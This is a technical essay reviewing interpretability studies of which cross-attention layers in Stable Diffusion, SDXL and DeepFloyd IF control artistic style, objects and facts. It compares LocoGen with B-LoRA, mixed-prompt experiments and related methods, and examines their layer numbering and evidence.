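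The short prompt can still be a useful check if someone looks at the images. If the selected layers receive only "a painting" and the house remains, those layers affect the style but not the object. Staniszewski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in SDXL and measured the results. They gave the selected layers a prompt with both a new word to write and a new scene. The new prompt changed the written word but largely left the scene as it was. The images had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the old scene and 0.44 to the new one, while the writing scored 0.33 for the new word and 0.20 for the old one.

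For objects, changing Snoopy to "dog", R2-D2 to "robot" or Nemo to "fish" shows where the model takes in the features that distinguish the character from others of its kind. This test would miss layers that respond equally to "snoopy" and "dog", for instance by drawing something with four legs. Changing a cat to a dog tests a broader feature, the kind of animal that appears.

For facts, the altered prompts name the office-holders at the time of the study, "Prince Charles" and "Joe Biden", although Charles had been king since September 2022. Repeating the experiment with current facts would require a new name for the president, and the model would already have to be able to draw that person. If the training images include nobody of that name, changing the prompt won't produce the right face, whichever layers receive it.

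### A cue that is needed and a cue that is enough

LocoGen uses one procedure for all three attributes, but its two scores answer different questions.

For style and objects, the score falls when the picture loses the style or object. Suppose layers 8 and 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 receive "dog" while the other 14 layers still receive "snoopy", and Snoopy turns into an ordinary dog. This shows that drawing Snoopy requires the "snoopy" prompt in layers 8 and 9. Having it in those two layers alone may not be enough, because Snoopy might also require it in several of the others.

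For facts, the score rises when the picture gains something. Suppose the same two layers receive "Joe Biden", the others receive "The President of the United States", and the model draws Biden. The name in those two layers was then enough to determine whose face appeared, but it may not have been necessary there, since putting it in two other layers might have worked as well. The test is also fairly easy, because a picture of Biden doesn't conflict with the prompt in the other layers. The evidence would have been stronger if the other layers had received another politician's name and the model had still drawn Biden.

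The two tests also fail in different circumstances. The test for style and objects misses groups of layers that back each other up, because each group can supply the attribute alone. Researchers have found such backups in language models, where other components can make up for much of the loss when one is disabled, about 70% in one study. The rest of the loss usually still shows, so backups tend to weaken a result without hiding it completely. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for cross-attention layers in these image models. The test for facts misses a group of layers that can change the face only in combination with another group.

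Comparing attributes is therefore difficult. If the search selects different layers for style and for facts, the model may handle the two differently, or the search may have tested for a necessary cue in one case and a sufficient cue in the other. Scoring every image against both the original and the altered prompt would reduce this problem without new images. The scoring doesn't have to use CLIP. *SplitFlux* (2025), which gives ranges of blocks in FLUX a second prompt, uses an object detector to measure how often the second prompt's content appears and a vision-language model to measure how often its style does.

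Hu's experiment on SDXL gives the altered prompt first to one block and then to all the blocks except that one. If "man" in a single block turns the woman into a man, the altered prompt in that block is enough to change her. If she stays a woman when every other block gets "man", the original prompt in that one block is enough to keep her. LocoGen could run this second test for Van Gogh by giving his name only to the selected layers and "a painting" to all the rest.

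## Which layers control style, objects and facts in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2?

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoGen finds that layers 8 and 9 of the 16 cross-attention layers control an artist's style, and that layers 6 and 7 control both objects and facts. OpenJourney gave the same result. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, style again starts at layer 8, but objects and facts start later than in the older model. Basu and colleagues report starting layers and widths that amount to the following runs:

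| Model | Width | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 | 8–9 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| OpenJourney | 2 | 8–9 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3 | 8–10 | 8–10 | 7–9 |

The entry for style in Stable Diffusion 2.1 is uncertain. The study's main text gives a width of two, but the caption to the score curves and the appendix give three, so layer 10 may not belong to that run.

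For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the width comes from a separate test. The experimenters started at layer 8 and gave "a painting" to one more layer at a time, until layers 8 to 16 had all received it. The CLIP-Score stopped falling noticeably after the second layer. Once layers 8 and 9 no longer receive Van Gogh's name, it seems to matter little whether the later layers do.

Five people also compared original images with altered ones and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu and colleagues count every rating above 1 as a success, which gives success rates of 96% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for OpenJourney, and 87% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Counting only ratings of 4 or 5 lowers these rates to 58%, 62% and 43%. The ratings show that the selected layers have an effect, but they don't show that the other layers have less, because the raters saw no images in which those layers had received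 the altered prompt.

### Which layers do these numbers refer to?

A starting layer of 8 could refer to layers counted from 1, as in the study's formulas, or to the appendix's separate list of key and value matrices. An error of one is also conceivable, because software usually counts from 0. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the three readings lead to different places:

| Reading | Style (8–9) | Objects and facts (6–7) |
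|---|---|---|
| Layers, counted from 1 | First and second up-block layers on the 16×16 grid | Last down-block layer on the 16×16 grid, and the middle block (8×8) |
| Layers, counted from 0 | Second and third up-block layers on the 16×16 grid | Middle block (8×8), and the first up-block layer on the 16×16 grid |
| Matrices, counted from 0 | First down-block layer on the 16×16 grid | Second down-block layer on the 32×32 grid |

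The first reading fits the study best because only it leaves nine layers, from layer 8 to the end, for the width test. The third reading also fails for Stable Diffusion 2.1. LocoGen always changes a layer's key and value matrices together, but a run of three matrices always separates one such pair. The run for facts would begin with the value matrix of the fourth layer and leave out its key matrix.

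In all three readings, layers on the 16×16 grid, near the middle of the U-Net, control style. Layers on the two coarsest grids control objects and facts in the first two readings, while layers on the 32×32 grid control them in the third. Layer numbers below start from 1, even for studies that count from 0.

### Architecture, training data or text encoder?

The layers that control style, objects and facts in OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney's images, match those in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues therefore suggest that the location of these layers depends more on the architecture than on the training or fine-tuning data.

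The comparison supports this only for fine-tuning data. OpenJourney started from Stable Diffusion's weights, which already reflected the original training images, and fine-tuning may not have changed which layers control what. Separating the effect of architecture from that of training data would require training the same network from scratch on different images.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 comes closer to that test because it has the same 16 cross-attention layers in the same order and was trained on a comparable amount of data. Only style stayed in place, though all three attributes should have if the architecture alone determined their location. Objects moved from layers 6–7 to layers 8–10, with no overlap, and facts moved from 6–7 to 7–9. The growth of these ranges from two layers to three can't explain the moves, since a three-layer range that included layers 6 and 7 would have to start at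 layer 5 or 6.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may be responsible, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP instead of CLIP. This is plausible, because key and value matrices are trained on one particular encoder's vectors. But a new encoder also requires new key and value matrices, so the two models differ in their learned weights as well as their encoders. Nobody has measured how much the controlling layers would differ between two training runs with the same encoder and different random starting weights.

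The evidence for the shift also comes from only a few prompts. The facts tested concern two offices, and the objects are four characters or animals. The study plots the average CLIP-Score of the candidate runs in both models, but with so few prompts, one unusual prompt could change which run scores best.

### Earlier evidence from mixed prompts

In 2023, a year before LocoGen, Voynov and colleagues found that the coarse layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 determine the object. They used two prompts, "red cube" and "green lizard", giving one to just three coarse layers, 6 to 8, and the other to the remaining 13 layers. The prompt given to the coarse layers determined whether the image showed a cube or a lizard, and the other prompt determined its colour.

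This agrees well with LocoGen's finding that layers 6 and 7 control objects, which is encouraging because the two tests involve very different changes. Turning a cube into a lizard changes the whole shape, whereas turning Snoopy into an ordinary dog mostly changes the features of one character.

The demonstration used a single pair of prompts. For their larger experiment, in which a growing group of layers switched to a second prompt, Voynov and colleagues combined 13 objects, 11 colours and 7 styles into prompts such as "green bicycle, oil painting". They used these eight groups:

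| Group | Layers that receive the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6–7 |
| 3 | 6–8 |
| 4 | 5–8 |
| 5 | 5–9 |
| 6 | 5–10 |
| 7 | 1–16 |

The object followed the coarse layers, while the colour required the full set. Style changed partly with the coarse layers and completely only in the last step. Voynov and colleagues conclude that every layer contributes something to style, but their groups can't establish this for each layer because the last step adds ten layers at once. The experiment does show that layers 5 to 10 did not determine the style by themselves. Those six layers include every layer that LocoGen selects for style in either version of Stable Diffusion.

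In a second analysis in the same paper, Voynov and colleagues measured attention instead of changing prompts. They combined 50 objects with 20 words for appearance, such as "fuzzy", "striped" and "vintage", and wrote each combination in both word orders, for a total of 2,000 prompts. Layers on the 8×8 and 16×16 grids gave proportionally more attention to the object, and layers on the 32×32 and 64×64 grids gave more to the appearance.

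### Is removing an artist's name the same test?

LocoGen places an artist's style in two coarse layers, while experiments with mixed prompts suggest that style depends on coarse and fine layers together. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments use different definitions of style and manipulate it in different ways.

The seven styles in the mixed prompts are watercolor, oil painting, vector art, pop art, 3D rendering, impressionism and graffiti, none of which is an artist. Most of these describe a medium or a surface, which fine layers could well supply. Van Gogh's name also brings large swirls in the sky, typical subjects and a palette. The swirls often span more than 32 pixels, the width of one patch on the 16×16 grid, so that grid is fine enough to lay them out. In LocoGen, colour is part of Van Gogh's style, whereas Voynov and colleagues name and score colour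 separately in every prompt.

The experiments also test different changes to the prompt. LocoGen replaces a style with "a painting", which names no other artist, while the mixed prompts give different styles to different layers. The same model could produce both results if a style appears fully only when both coarse and fine layers receive its name. Giving layers 8 and 9 "a painting" would then weaken or remove the style, so LocoGen would select those layers. Giving the coarse layers "graffiti" and the fine layers "impressionism" would leave neither style with all the layers it needs, so the picture would end up somewhere between the two.

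Human ratings fit this explanation. Across the three models above and SDXL, raters gave a score of 4 or 5 to 87% of the changed facts and 62% of the changed objects, but only 38% of the changed styles. They considered the style completely gone in just 14% of cases. Some of Van Gogh's style usually remained, as we would expect if the other 14 layers, which still received the artist's name, also contributed to it. People may also find it harder to say that a style is completely gone than that a face has changed.

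However, the CLIP-Score levels off after two layers, which suggests that the later layers add little. This evidence is limited because the test changed only layers 8 to 16, while layers 1 to 7 still received "Van Gogh" throughout. The score may also be insensitive to traces of a style that people notice.

Neither study tried a direct comparison, giving "Monet" to layers 8 and 9 and "Van Gogh" to the rest. A picture that looked like a Monet would show that those two layers determine which artist's style appears. A mixture would show that they are necessary for a full Van Gogh but not sufficient for a Monet.

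### Newer evidence on the same 16 layers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 revisit the 16-layer models, usually to edit, protect or copy a style. They place style in or near the middle of the network, but their results differ on which individual layers control it.

In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most similar to the earlier ones. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 two prompts, such as "lion" and "cat", and divided the network by layer order instead of grid size. All the layers up to a certain point received the first prompt, and the later layers received the second. The researchers tried every split between the seven blocks that contain cross-attention.

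For many pairs, the best place to switch was just after the middle block, between layers 7 and 8. The picture then usually kept the shape of the first concept and took stylistic details from the second. LocoGen's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 put the boundary in the same place, with objects in layers 6–7 and style in layers 8–9. The blending result also suggests that the fine layers in the up blocks matter more for appearance than those in the down blocks, which the mixed prompts did not settle. However, Olearo and colleagues chose the split by eye, and some pairs blended better with an earlier or later switch. Their survey of 100 people compared this method with other blending methods but did not compare different splits.

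In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects and bypassed one attention block at a time, passing its input on unchanged. Bypassing the block that contains layer 10 removed the style almost entirely. Objects degraded most without the block that contains layer 9, though they remained visible.

Both blocks work on the 16×16 grid, which independently supports the finding that a style can depend on a coarse layer. As in LocoGen's result for Stable Diffusion 1.5, objects come before style, though both lie later than LocoGen places them. The match would be closer if LocoGen's layer numbers actually started at 0, since style would then belong to layers 9 and 10. But the experiments aren't equivalent, because removing a block also removes its self-attention and other processing, not just the text. The published evidence for the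 choice of blocks is a set of example pictures, without scores for each block.

Cywiński and Deja then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, on the output of the block containing layer 10. To remove a style, they had to suppress only one of 20,480 features at each denoising step. This confirms that the block's output contains information about style, but that information may have entered earlier, because the output also includes what layers 8 and 9 contributed.

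Layer 10 also stands out in a third study, *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025), which examined which layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 respond most to artists' names. *StyleProtect* combined 30 artists with five common objects in prompts such as "a dog in the style of ClaudeMonet" and recorded how strongly each layer attended to the artist and to the object. Layers 6 to 10 attended more to the artist, and the difference was greatest in layer 10. Layer 10 again showed the greatest difference between style and content when the attention maps were compared with a separate network's description of the image's style.

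This contradicts the attention analysis by Voynov and colleagues, in which the coarse layers favoured the object. Word choice may partly explain the difference, since an artist's name conveys more than "fuzzy" or "vintage". Word order may also contribute. The artist comes last in the example prompt, and CLIP's causal attention lets the vector for "ClaudeMonet" carry information about the dog, but not the other way round. A layer that attends to the artist's name may therefore also receive information about the dog. Voynov and colleagues avoided this problem by using both word orders.

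Attention shows where a layer takes information from, not what would happen to the picture without it. Tang and colleagues used their analysis to add faint noise to artworks so that a model fine-tuned on them fails to copy the artist. They compute the noise using the four layers that showed the largest difference between style and content (6, 8, 10 and 13). The similarity between the copied and the original style was 0.23 with these four layers, 0.24 with layers 6 to 10 and 0.25 with layer 10 alone, where lower values mean better protection. By a second measure of style, layer 10 alone protected slightly better than the other two sets. The differences are small, and the comparison included no set of layers that respond weakly to style, so it gives little evidence that the choice of layers matters.

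### A split that leaves style out of the coarse layers

*DEADiff* (2024) assigns the layers almost the opposite roles. It describes a method for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that copies the style of a reference picture into a new image. The method feeds the reference's content into layers 5 to 9 and its style into the other 11 layers. LocoGen's two style layers, 8 and 9, are therefore in the content group, while layer 10 is in the style group.

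This division remains in use. Lin, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt*, apply a reference style at full strength in the same 11 layers, which they call primary, and at a strength of 0.05 in the five others, which they call auxiliary. They took the distinction from earlier studies and did not search for the layers themselves. But they did test what happens when the auxiliary layers receive the style at different strengths:

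| Strength in layers 5–9 | Similarity to the reference style | Requested subject and its attributes | Other objects copied from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.353 | 0.773 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.381 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.762 | 0.030 |

Higher values are better in the first two result columns and worse in the last. Even a weak signal in the coarse layers made the style more similar to the reference. A strong signal increased that similarity only slightly more, while making the requested subject less accurate and adding more unwanted objects. The coarse layers can contribute to style, but they also carry content, so designers have a practical reason to keep a reference picture mostly out of them, even if an artist's name has a strong effect there.

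Lin and colleagues also varied which of the five auxiliary layers received the weak signal, in a shorter training run with fewer pictures. Style similarity was 0.395 when none of them received it, 0.406 with layers 5 and 6, 0.407 with layer 7 and 0.420 with all five. It was only 0.397 with layers 8 and 9, the pair that LocoGen selects for style.

This fits poorly with LocoGen's result but doesn't refute it. In these runs, 11 other layers already received the style at full strength, so the test measures how much two more layers add, while LocoGen measures how much is lost when two layers don't receive the artist's name. The style also comes from a picture, through newly trained key and value matrices, rather than from a name in the prompt. Each variant required its own training, and the paper gives no spread for these scores, so differences of one or two hundredths may be partly due to chance.

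For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Lin and colleagues reused the same split without examining the layers again. Style similarity was 0.401, compared with 0.424 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same test, but the images matched their prompts slightly better. They call this transfer preliminary and leave the analysis of individual layers in other models to future work, so their result doesn't show whether objects and facts move to later layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1, as the 2024 LocoGen paper found.

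## Which layers control them in SDXL?

In SDXL, LocoGen finds that a short run of cross-attention layers starting at layer 45 of 70 controls both an artist's style and facts, and that a run starting at layer 15 controls objects. The length of these runs is less clear, because Basu and colleagues give different widths in different parts of their 2024 study:

| Attribute | Starting layer | Width in the main text | Width in the caption to the score curves | Width in the appendix |
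|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 45 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Facts | 45 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Objects | 15 | 5 | Not given | 5 |

Only the widths for objects agree. The appendix gives one width for the whole model, found by searching near the share of layers that had been enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two of 16 layers would be about nine of 70, so LocoGen had to change a smaller share of the layers in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, whether the right width is three or five.

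The human raters gave the change in SDXL a 4 or 5 in 50% of cases, a share between those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. The appendix also shows SDXL pictures for five style prompts, two facts and one object, Snoopy. All eight captions name OpenJourney instead of SDXL. This must be a copying error, because OpenJourney has only 16 cross-attention layers and so has no layer 45.

### From layer numbers to places in the network

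SDXL's cross-attention layers come in eleven stacks of two or ten layers. Counting them in the order of computation shows where layers 15 and 45 lie:

| Part of the U-Net | Stacks × layers per stack | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| First down block with cross-attention | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1–2, 3–4 |
| Last down block | 2 × 10 = 20 | 5–14, 15–24 |
| Middle block | 1 × 10 = 10 | 25–34 |
| First up block | 3 × 10 = 30 | 35–44, 45–54, 55–64 |
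| Second up block | 3 × 2 = 6 | 65–66, 67–68, 69–70 |

Layer 15 is the first layer of the second stack in the last down block (4 + 10 + 1). Layer 45 is the first layer of the second stack in the first up block (4 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 1). A run of three or five layers fits inside either stack, so the conflict over widths doesn't affect the location.

SDXL's configuration file seems to contradict this count. In the Hugging Face thread *Discrepancy between number of transformer layers in config and paper*, Sahiljain314 pointed out that the file lists one transformer layer per stack at the finest level, where the SDXL paper lists none. According to the reply, the software ignores this entry because the block at that level contains no transformer layers. If the entry counted, SDXL would have 75 cross-attention layers, and layers 15 and 45 would each fall one stack earlier.

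The location also depends on how Basu and colleagues numbered the layers. Counting from 0 would move both starting points by one layer but leave them in the same stacks. The order of the blocks matters more, because layer 45 would belong to the third stack of the first up block instead of the second if the SDXL numbering put the middle block last. The appendix lists the layers of the other four models in the order down, middle, up. If the numbers referred to separate key and value matrices, both starting points would lie in the last down block, but this is unlikely because the main text refers to 70 cross-attention layers.

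If positions are counted in stacks, the results for SDXL resemble those for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has one layer per stack. In both models, the run of layers that controls objects starts in the last stack of the down blocks, and the run that controls style lies within the first two stacks of the up blocks. The pattern doesn't hold for facts, which share their layers with objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and with style in SDXL.

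SDXL's object layers and style layers both work on the 32×32 grid, so the difference between coarse and fine layers can't explain why their roles differ, although it helped explain the experiments with mixed prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Whether the layers come before or after the middle block may matter more.

### Training a few stacks on one picture

In 2024, Frenkel, Vinker and colleagues, in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*, looked for content and style in SDXL in a different way. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

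$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The thin matrices $A$ and $B$ together contain far fewer numbers than $W_0$. B-LoRA trains such corrections in two stacks until the prompt "A [v]", where [v] is a placeholder word, reproduces a single picture. A user can then combine the content correction from one picture with the style correction from another.

To choose the two stacks, Frenkel and colleagues divided the U-Net into eight parts, numbered 0 to 7. Parts 1 to 6 are the six stacks of ten layers, and parts 0 and 7 contain the two-layer stacks at either end. The researchers trained each part alone and each pair of parts together, then compared the resulting pictures by eye.

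Parts 4 and 5 gave the best results, with content in part 4 and style in part 5. B-LoRA code on Hugging Face uses the same two stacks, named `up_blocks.0.attentions.0` for content and `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` for style. The names count from 0, so these are the first two stacks of the first up block, layers 35–44 and 45–54.

Parts 2 and 5 also reproduced the picture satisfactorily. Part 2 consists of layers 15–24, the stack in which LocoGen locates control over objects. Frenkel and colleagues preferred part 4 because they expected that, with part 2, the style correction would also have to learn content details.

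This experiment shows where training can store a new picture, which may not be where the original model takes in the same information from a prompt. The code also selects every trained weight in a stack, not just the key and value matrices of its cross-attention layers, so the results apply to the stack as a whole.

Frenkel and colleagues came closer to LocoGen when they gave different stacks of a trained model different prompts, with [c] standing for the learned content and [s] for the learned style. They tried five arrangements:

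| Prompt in the selected stack | Prompt in all other stacks |
|---|---|
| None selected | "A [c] in [s] style" |
| "A [c]" in part 4 | "A [s]" |
| "A [s]" in part 5 | "A [c]" |
| "A [c]" in part 4 | "A [c] in [s] style" |
| "A [s]" in part 5 | "A [c] in [s] style" |

The fourth arrangement often gave the best pictures, especially for scenes with many elements. If only part 4 took in content, the second arrangement should have worked just as well, since the only difference is that its other stacks don't receive the content word. So the other stacks may also make some use of that word. The evidence is weak, because Frenkel and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and had already changed the weights of parts 4 and 5.

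### Separating the subject from the background

*Abstract-LoRA* (September 2026) addressed B-LoRA's difficulty with complex scenes. Hu suspected that "content" covers both the main subject and the background, and looked for a separate stack for each. The experiment used the unmodified SDXL model, so it is more comparable to LocoGen than B-LoRA's training runs are.

Hu calls the stacks B1, B2 and B3. B2 (layers 35–44) is B-LoRA's content stack, and B3 (layers 45–54) is its style stack. Changing "woman" to "man" only in the prompt given to B2 changed the person in the selfie but not the background. Changing "plain background" to "complex background" only in the prompt given to B1 changed the background but not the woman.

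Hu inspected the images for several pairs of prompts and measured the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images and prompts. The paper doesn't give the scores, the number of pairs or B1's location in the network. B1 might be the down-block stack that LocoGen identifies as controlling objects, but the published description isn't detailed enough to tell.

Training results support the idea that B2 alone misses part of the content. Hu trained corrections on photographs and paintings and combined them in 80 pairs across four kinds of complex scene. Adding the correction for B1 raised the average content score from 0.45 to 0.57 and lowered the average style score from 0.92 to 0.86. The higher content score doesn't show that B1 is specifically a background stack, because a third correction gives the model more capacity to copy the photograph and Hu did not try adding a different stack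 instead.

Hu did not test style separately, but took B3 from B-LoRA. *Abstract-LoRA* therefore adds evidence about content and none about where style enters.

### Agreement on style

| Layers | Name in the code | LocoGen | B-LoRA | Abstract-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | `down_blocks.2.attentions.1` | Objects | Content, as a second choice | No result stated |
| 35–44 | `up_blocks.0.attentions.0` | No attribute | Content | Subject |
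| 45–54 | `up_blocks.0.attentions.1` | Style and facts | Style | Style, adopted from B-LoRA |

LocoGen and B-LoRA both place style in layers 45–54, and LocoGen narrows it to the first three or five. Their agreement is valuable because their methods are very different. LocoGen withholds an artist's name from layers that normally receive it, while B-LoRA uses a picture to learn a correction to the layers' weights. Together they suggest that these layers must receive the artist's name to render a known style fully, and that changing their weights can be enough to add a new style.

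Frenkel and colleagues mention a third method, InstantStyle, which feeds a description of a reference picture into SDXL without training the model on that picture. InstantStyle also uses part 5 for style.

What counts as style differs somewhat between these methods. In B-LoRA, an object's colour often ends up in the style correction, so a new style can change a colour that is part of the object's identity. Frenkel and colleagues suggest applying the object's own style correction at 40–50% of its strength to keep the original colours. The style correction can also pick up background objects from the reference picture.

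LocoGen's result could also partly reflect colour, but colour alone would not explain why the brushstrokes change. Layers 45–54 probably influence appearance in general, including colour and an artist's style.

### Do objects belong to a down block or an up block?

The studies disagree about which layers control objects. LocoGen selects layers 15–19, in a down block, while B-LoRA and *Abstract-LoRA* point to layers 35–44, in an up block.

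The disagreement may be mostly about which of two stacks matters more. B-LoRA's second choice for content was the stack that LocoGen selects for objects. LocoGen selects only the run of layers with the lowest score, so a run in layers 35–44 could have scored almost as low. The model may need an object's name in both stacks to generate the object, or either stack may be able to supply part of it.

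The number of layers changed at once could affect the ranking. LocoGen gave a different prompt to at most five adjacent layers, while Hu changed a whole stack of ten. If several layers in 35–44 can each supply Snoopy's features, the image could still show him when five of them receive "dog". Layers 15–19 would then look more important even if the whole up-block stack had the stronger effect.

The prompts also test different changes. A woman and a man taking a selfie can have the same pose and outline. Snoopy and an ordinary dog differ in body shape, and Snoopy usually appears as a cartoon while an ordinary dog usually appears in a photograph. What B-LoRA calls content is broader, since it includes the layout of the whole picture. The experiments could be consistent if a down-block stack matters more for an object's outline and an up-block stack matters more for the features that distinguish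 one person from another.

A skip connection also links the blocks of the two stacks, so the cue for an object could enter in the down block and become visible in the up block.

Results from the other models give no reason to expect a fixed place for objects. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, LocoGen itself places them in the up blocks. An experiment could settle the question for SDXL by giving the altered prompt to layers 15–24 in one run and layers 35–44 in another, using both Snoopy and the woman in the selfie. Staniszewski and colleagues tested all 70 layers with one set of prompts, but only for text in images.

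Facts are harder to check because neither B-LoRA nor *Abstract-LoRA* tested office-holders. A stack for appearance could plausibly turn one man in a suit into another, but the British monarch is a more demanding case. If SDXL draws Elizabeth II for that prompt, as its training images suggest, LocoGen's swap to "Prince Charles" from layer 45 onwards turns a woman into a man. In Hu's experiment, the same kind of change came from layers 35–44. Different prompts could explain the difference in layers, but it shows that "person" is not a single attribute with one obvious location.

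### Is one stack enough for content?

Later work offers two explanations for why B-LoRA struggles with complex pictures. One is that content needs more than one stack, and the other is that B-LoRA chose suitable stacks but trained them in an unsuitable way.

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *UnZipLoRA*, favour the first explanation. Their method separates the subject and style of a single picture, and they found B-LoRA's division too coarse for this. They assigned an additional stack to the subject and all the stacks of the second up block to style. (Their supplement places B-LoRA's own style stack in that second up block, whereas the B-LoRA code places it in the first.)

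Liu and colleagues asked 34 people to compare results with and without these assignments. The participants preferred the results with the assignments in 86% of comparisons for style but only 55% for the subject. This suggests that the finer layers, 65–70, can also help reproduce a style.

However, some of the improvement may come from extra capacity rather than the location, because Liu and colleagues trained every column of the correction matrices in the assigned stacks but only the most important 30% elsewhere. They also assigned stacks only in the up blocks, so their results don't show whether layers 15–24 matter for objects.

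The second explanation comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ConsisLoRA*, who kept B-LoRA's two stacks and changed the training. Instead of the usual error between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$, they used the error between the original latent $z_0$ and the latent $\hat{z}_0$ that follows from the predicted noise. The two errors differ by a factor that depends on the step:

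$$\|z_0 - \hat{z}_0\|^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ measures how much of the original picture remains at step $t$. The factor is about 0.11 when $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.9, and 9 when it is 0.1. The new loss therefore gives far more weight to very noisy steps, when the model determines the picture's overall structure. Standard training puts more emphasis on local detail.

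Chen and colleagues report that their method preserved content better and matched style more closely than B-LoRA on 400 pairs of content and style pictures. They also trained content and style one after the other instead of together, so the loss may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the result shows that layers 35–44 can hold more of a picture's structure than B-LoRA's results suggested. The success of extra stacks in *UnZipLoRA* and *Abstract-LoRA* is therefore weaker evidence that the original model spreads content over several stacks.

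### Sending object words and style words to different blocks

If LocoGen's findings about SDXL are correct, object words should matter most in the down blocks and style words in the up blocks. *Local Prompt Adaptation for Style-Consistent Multi-Object Generation in Diffusion Models* (Sanjyal, 2025) bases its method on a similar division. For the prompt "A cat on a flying car in vaporwave style", the method sends only the words for the cat and the car to the down blocks during early denoising steps, then only "vaporwave" to the middle and up blocks during later steps.

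On 50 prompts that combined several objects with a style, the similarity between image and prompt rose from 0.361 for ordinary SDXL to 0.369, and the style score rose from 0.280 to 0.288. On a public benchmark without style instructions, SDXL's score stayed at 0.324.

A comparison of variants gives little support for sending object words to the down blocks. With the same range of denoising steps, the full method scored 0.340 for the prompt and 0.268 for style, while a variant that intervened only late scored 0.346 and 0.268. Both prompt scores are below the 0.361 of ordinary SDXL in the main comparison, although the late variant scored 0.369 there. This inconsistency makes even the small overall gain uncertain.

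Sanjyal changed both which layers receive the words and when they receive them. Late style words could therefore help because the model refines colour and texture in the later steps, whichever layers receive the words. The method's up blocks also include layers 35–44, which B-LoRA and *Abstract-LoRA* associate with content, so the method can't show which of the two up-block stacks needs the style words.

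## Why do the controlling layers in DeepFloyd depend on the prompt?

In Stable Diffusion and SDXL, LocoGen gives each attribute its own run of layers. In DeepFloyd IF, the selected layers instead changed from prompt to prompt. Van Gogh's style depended on a run starting at layer 12 of 22, but Monet's on a run starting at layer 16. The US president's face depended on a run starting at layer 12, and the British monarch's on one starting at layer 6. With the width of three that Basu and colleagues give for DeepFloyd, the runs lie here:

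| Prompt | Layers | Place in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| "The British Monarch" | 6–8 | Down blocks, one layer on the 16×16 grid and two on the 8×8 grid |
| "The President of the United States" | 12–14 | Up blocks, 8×8 grid |
| "Women working in garden in Van Gogh style" | 12–14 | Up blocks, 8×8 grid |
| "Ocean in Monet Style" | 16–18 | Up blocks, 16×16 grid |

If the numbering starts at 0, every run moves one layer later, but the runs for Van Gogh and Monet still don't overlap.

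### A conclusion from four prompts

These four prompts appear in the study's main text and on its poster, which shows one original and one altered picture for each. None tests an object, although Basu and colleagues extend the conclusion to all attributes. The human study also did not include DeepFloyd. It used 132 pairs of pictures, 33 from each of the other four models.

The two style prompts differ in scene as well as artist, with one asking for an ocean and the other for women in a garden, so the scene could be the reason for the different layers. Gender could similarly explain the different layers for the two offices, since only the monarch's swap is likely to turn a woman into a man.

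Chance could also produce a pattern like this. A run of three layers can start in 20 places in DeepFloyd. If LocoGen picked a place at random for each of four prompts, at least two of them would share a starting layer 27% of the time, so the match between Van Gogh and the president is not evidence of a hidden order. The altered pictures also don't show that other layers have less effect. The most direct check would be to give layers 12–14 the altered prompt for Monet and layers 16–18 the altered prompt for Van Gogh. If each style disappeared with either set of layers, the two artists would not need separate locations.

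Part of the contrast with the other models may arise because LocoGen reports averages for Stable Diffusion and SDXL, which hide any differences between prompts. But the poster shows both Van Gogh's and Monet's styles changing at layer 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so one run of layers can work for both artists in that model, even if it isn't the best for each.

### Text and image in the same attention layer

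DeepFloyd differs from the other models in how its U-Net takes in the prompt. T5 produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. According to the configuration file on Hugging Face, a projection shared by the whole U-Net reduces each vector to 2,816 numbers. Each attention layer then applies its own key and value matrices.

Staniszewski and colleagues explain that DeepFloyd joins the keys and values from the text with others computed from the image:

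$$K = \begin{bmatrix} hW^K_{\text{image}} \\ cW^K_{\text{text}} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{bmatrix} hW^V_{\text{image}} \\ cW^V_{\text{text}} \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $h$ is the image representation and $c$ the text embedding after the shared projection. A single softmax covers both parts, so each image position divides its attention between the prompt's tokens and the other image positions. We can write the result for position $i$ as

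$$\text{output}_i = \beta_i\,t_i + (1-\beta_i)\,g_i$$

where $t_i$ is a weighted average of the text values, $g_i$ is a weighted average of the image values, and $\beta_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the text. In an ordinary cross-attention layer, $\beta_i$ is always 1. In DeepFloyd it can be anything between 0 and 1, and it can differ between layers, positions and prompts.

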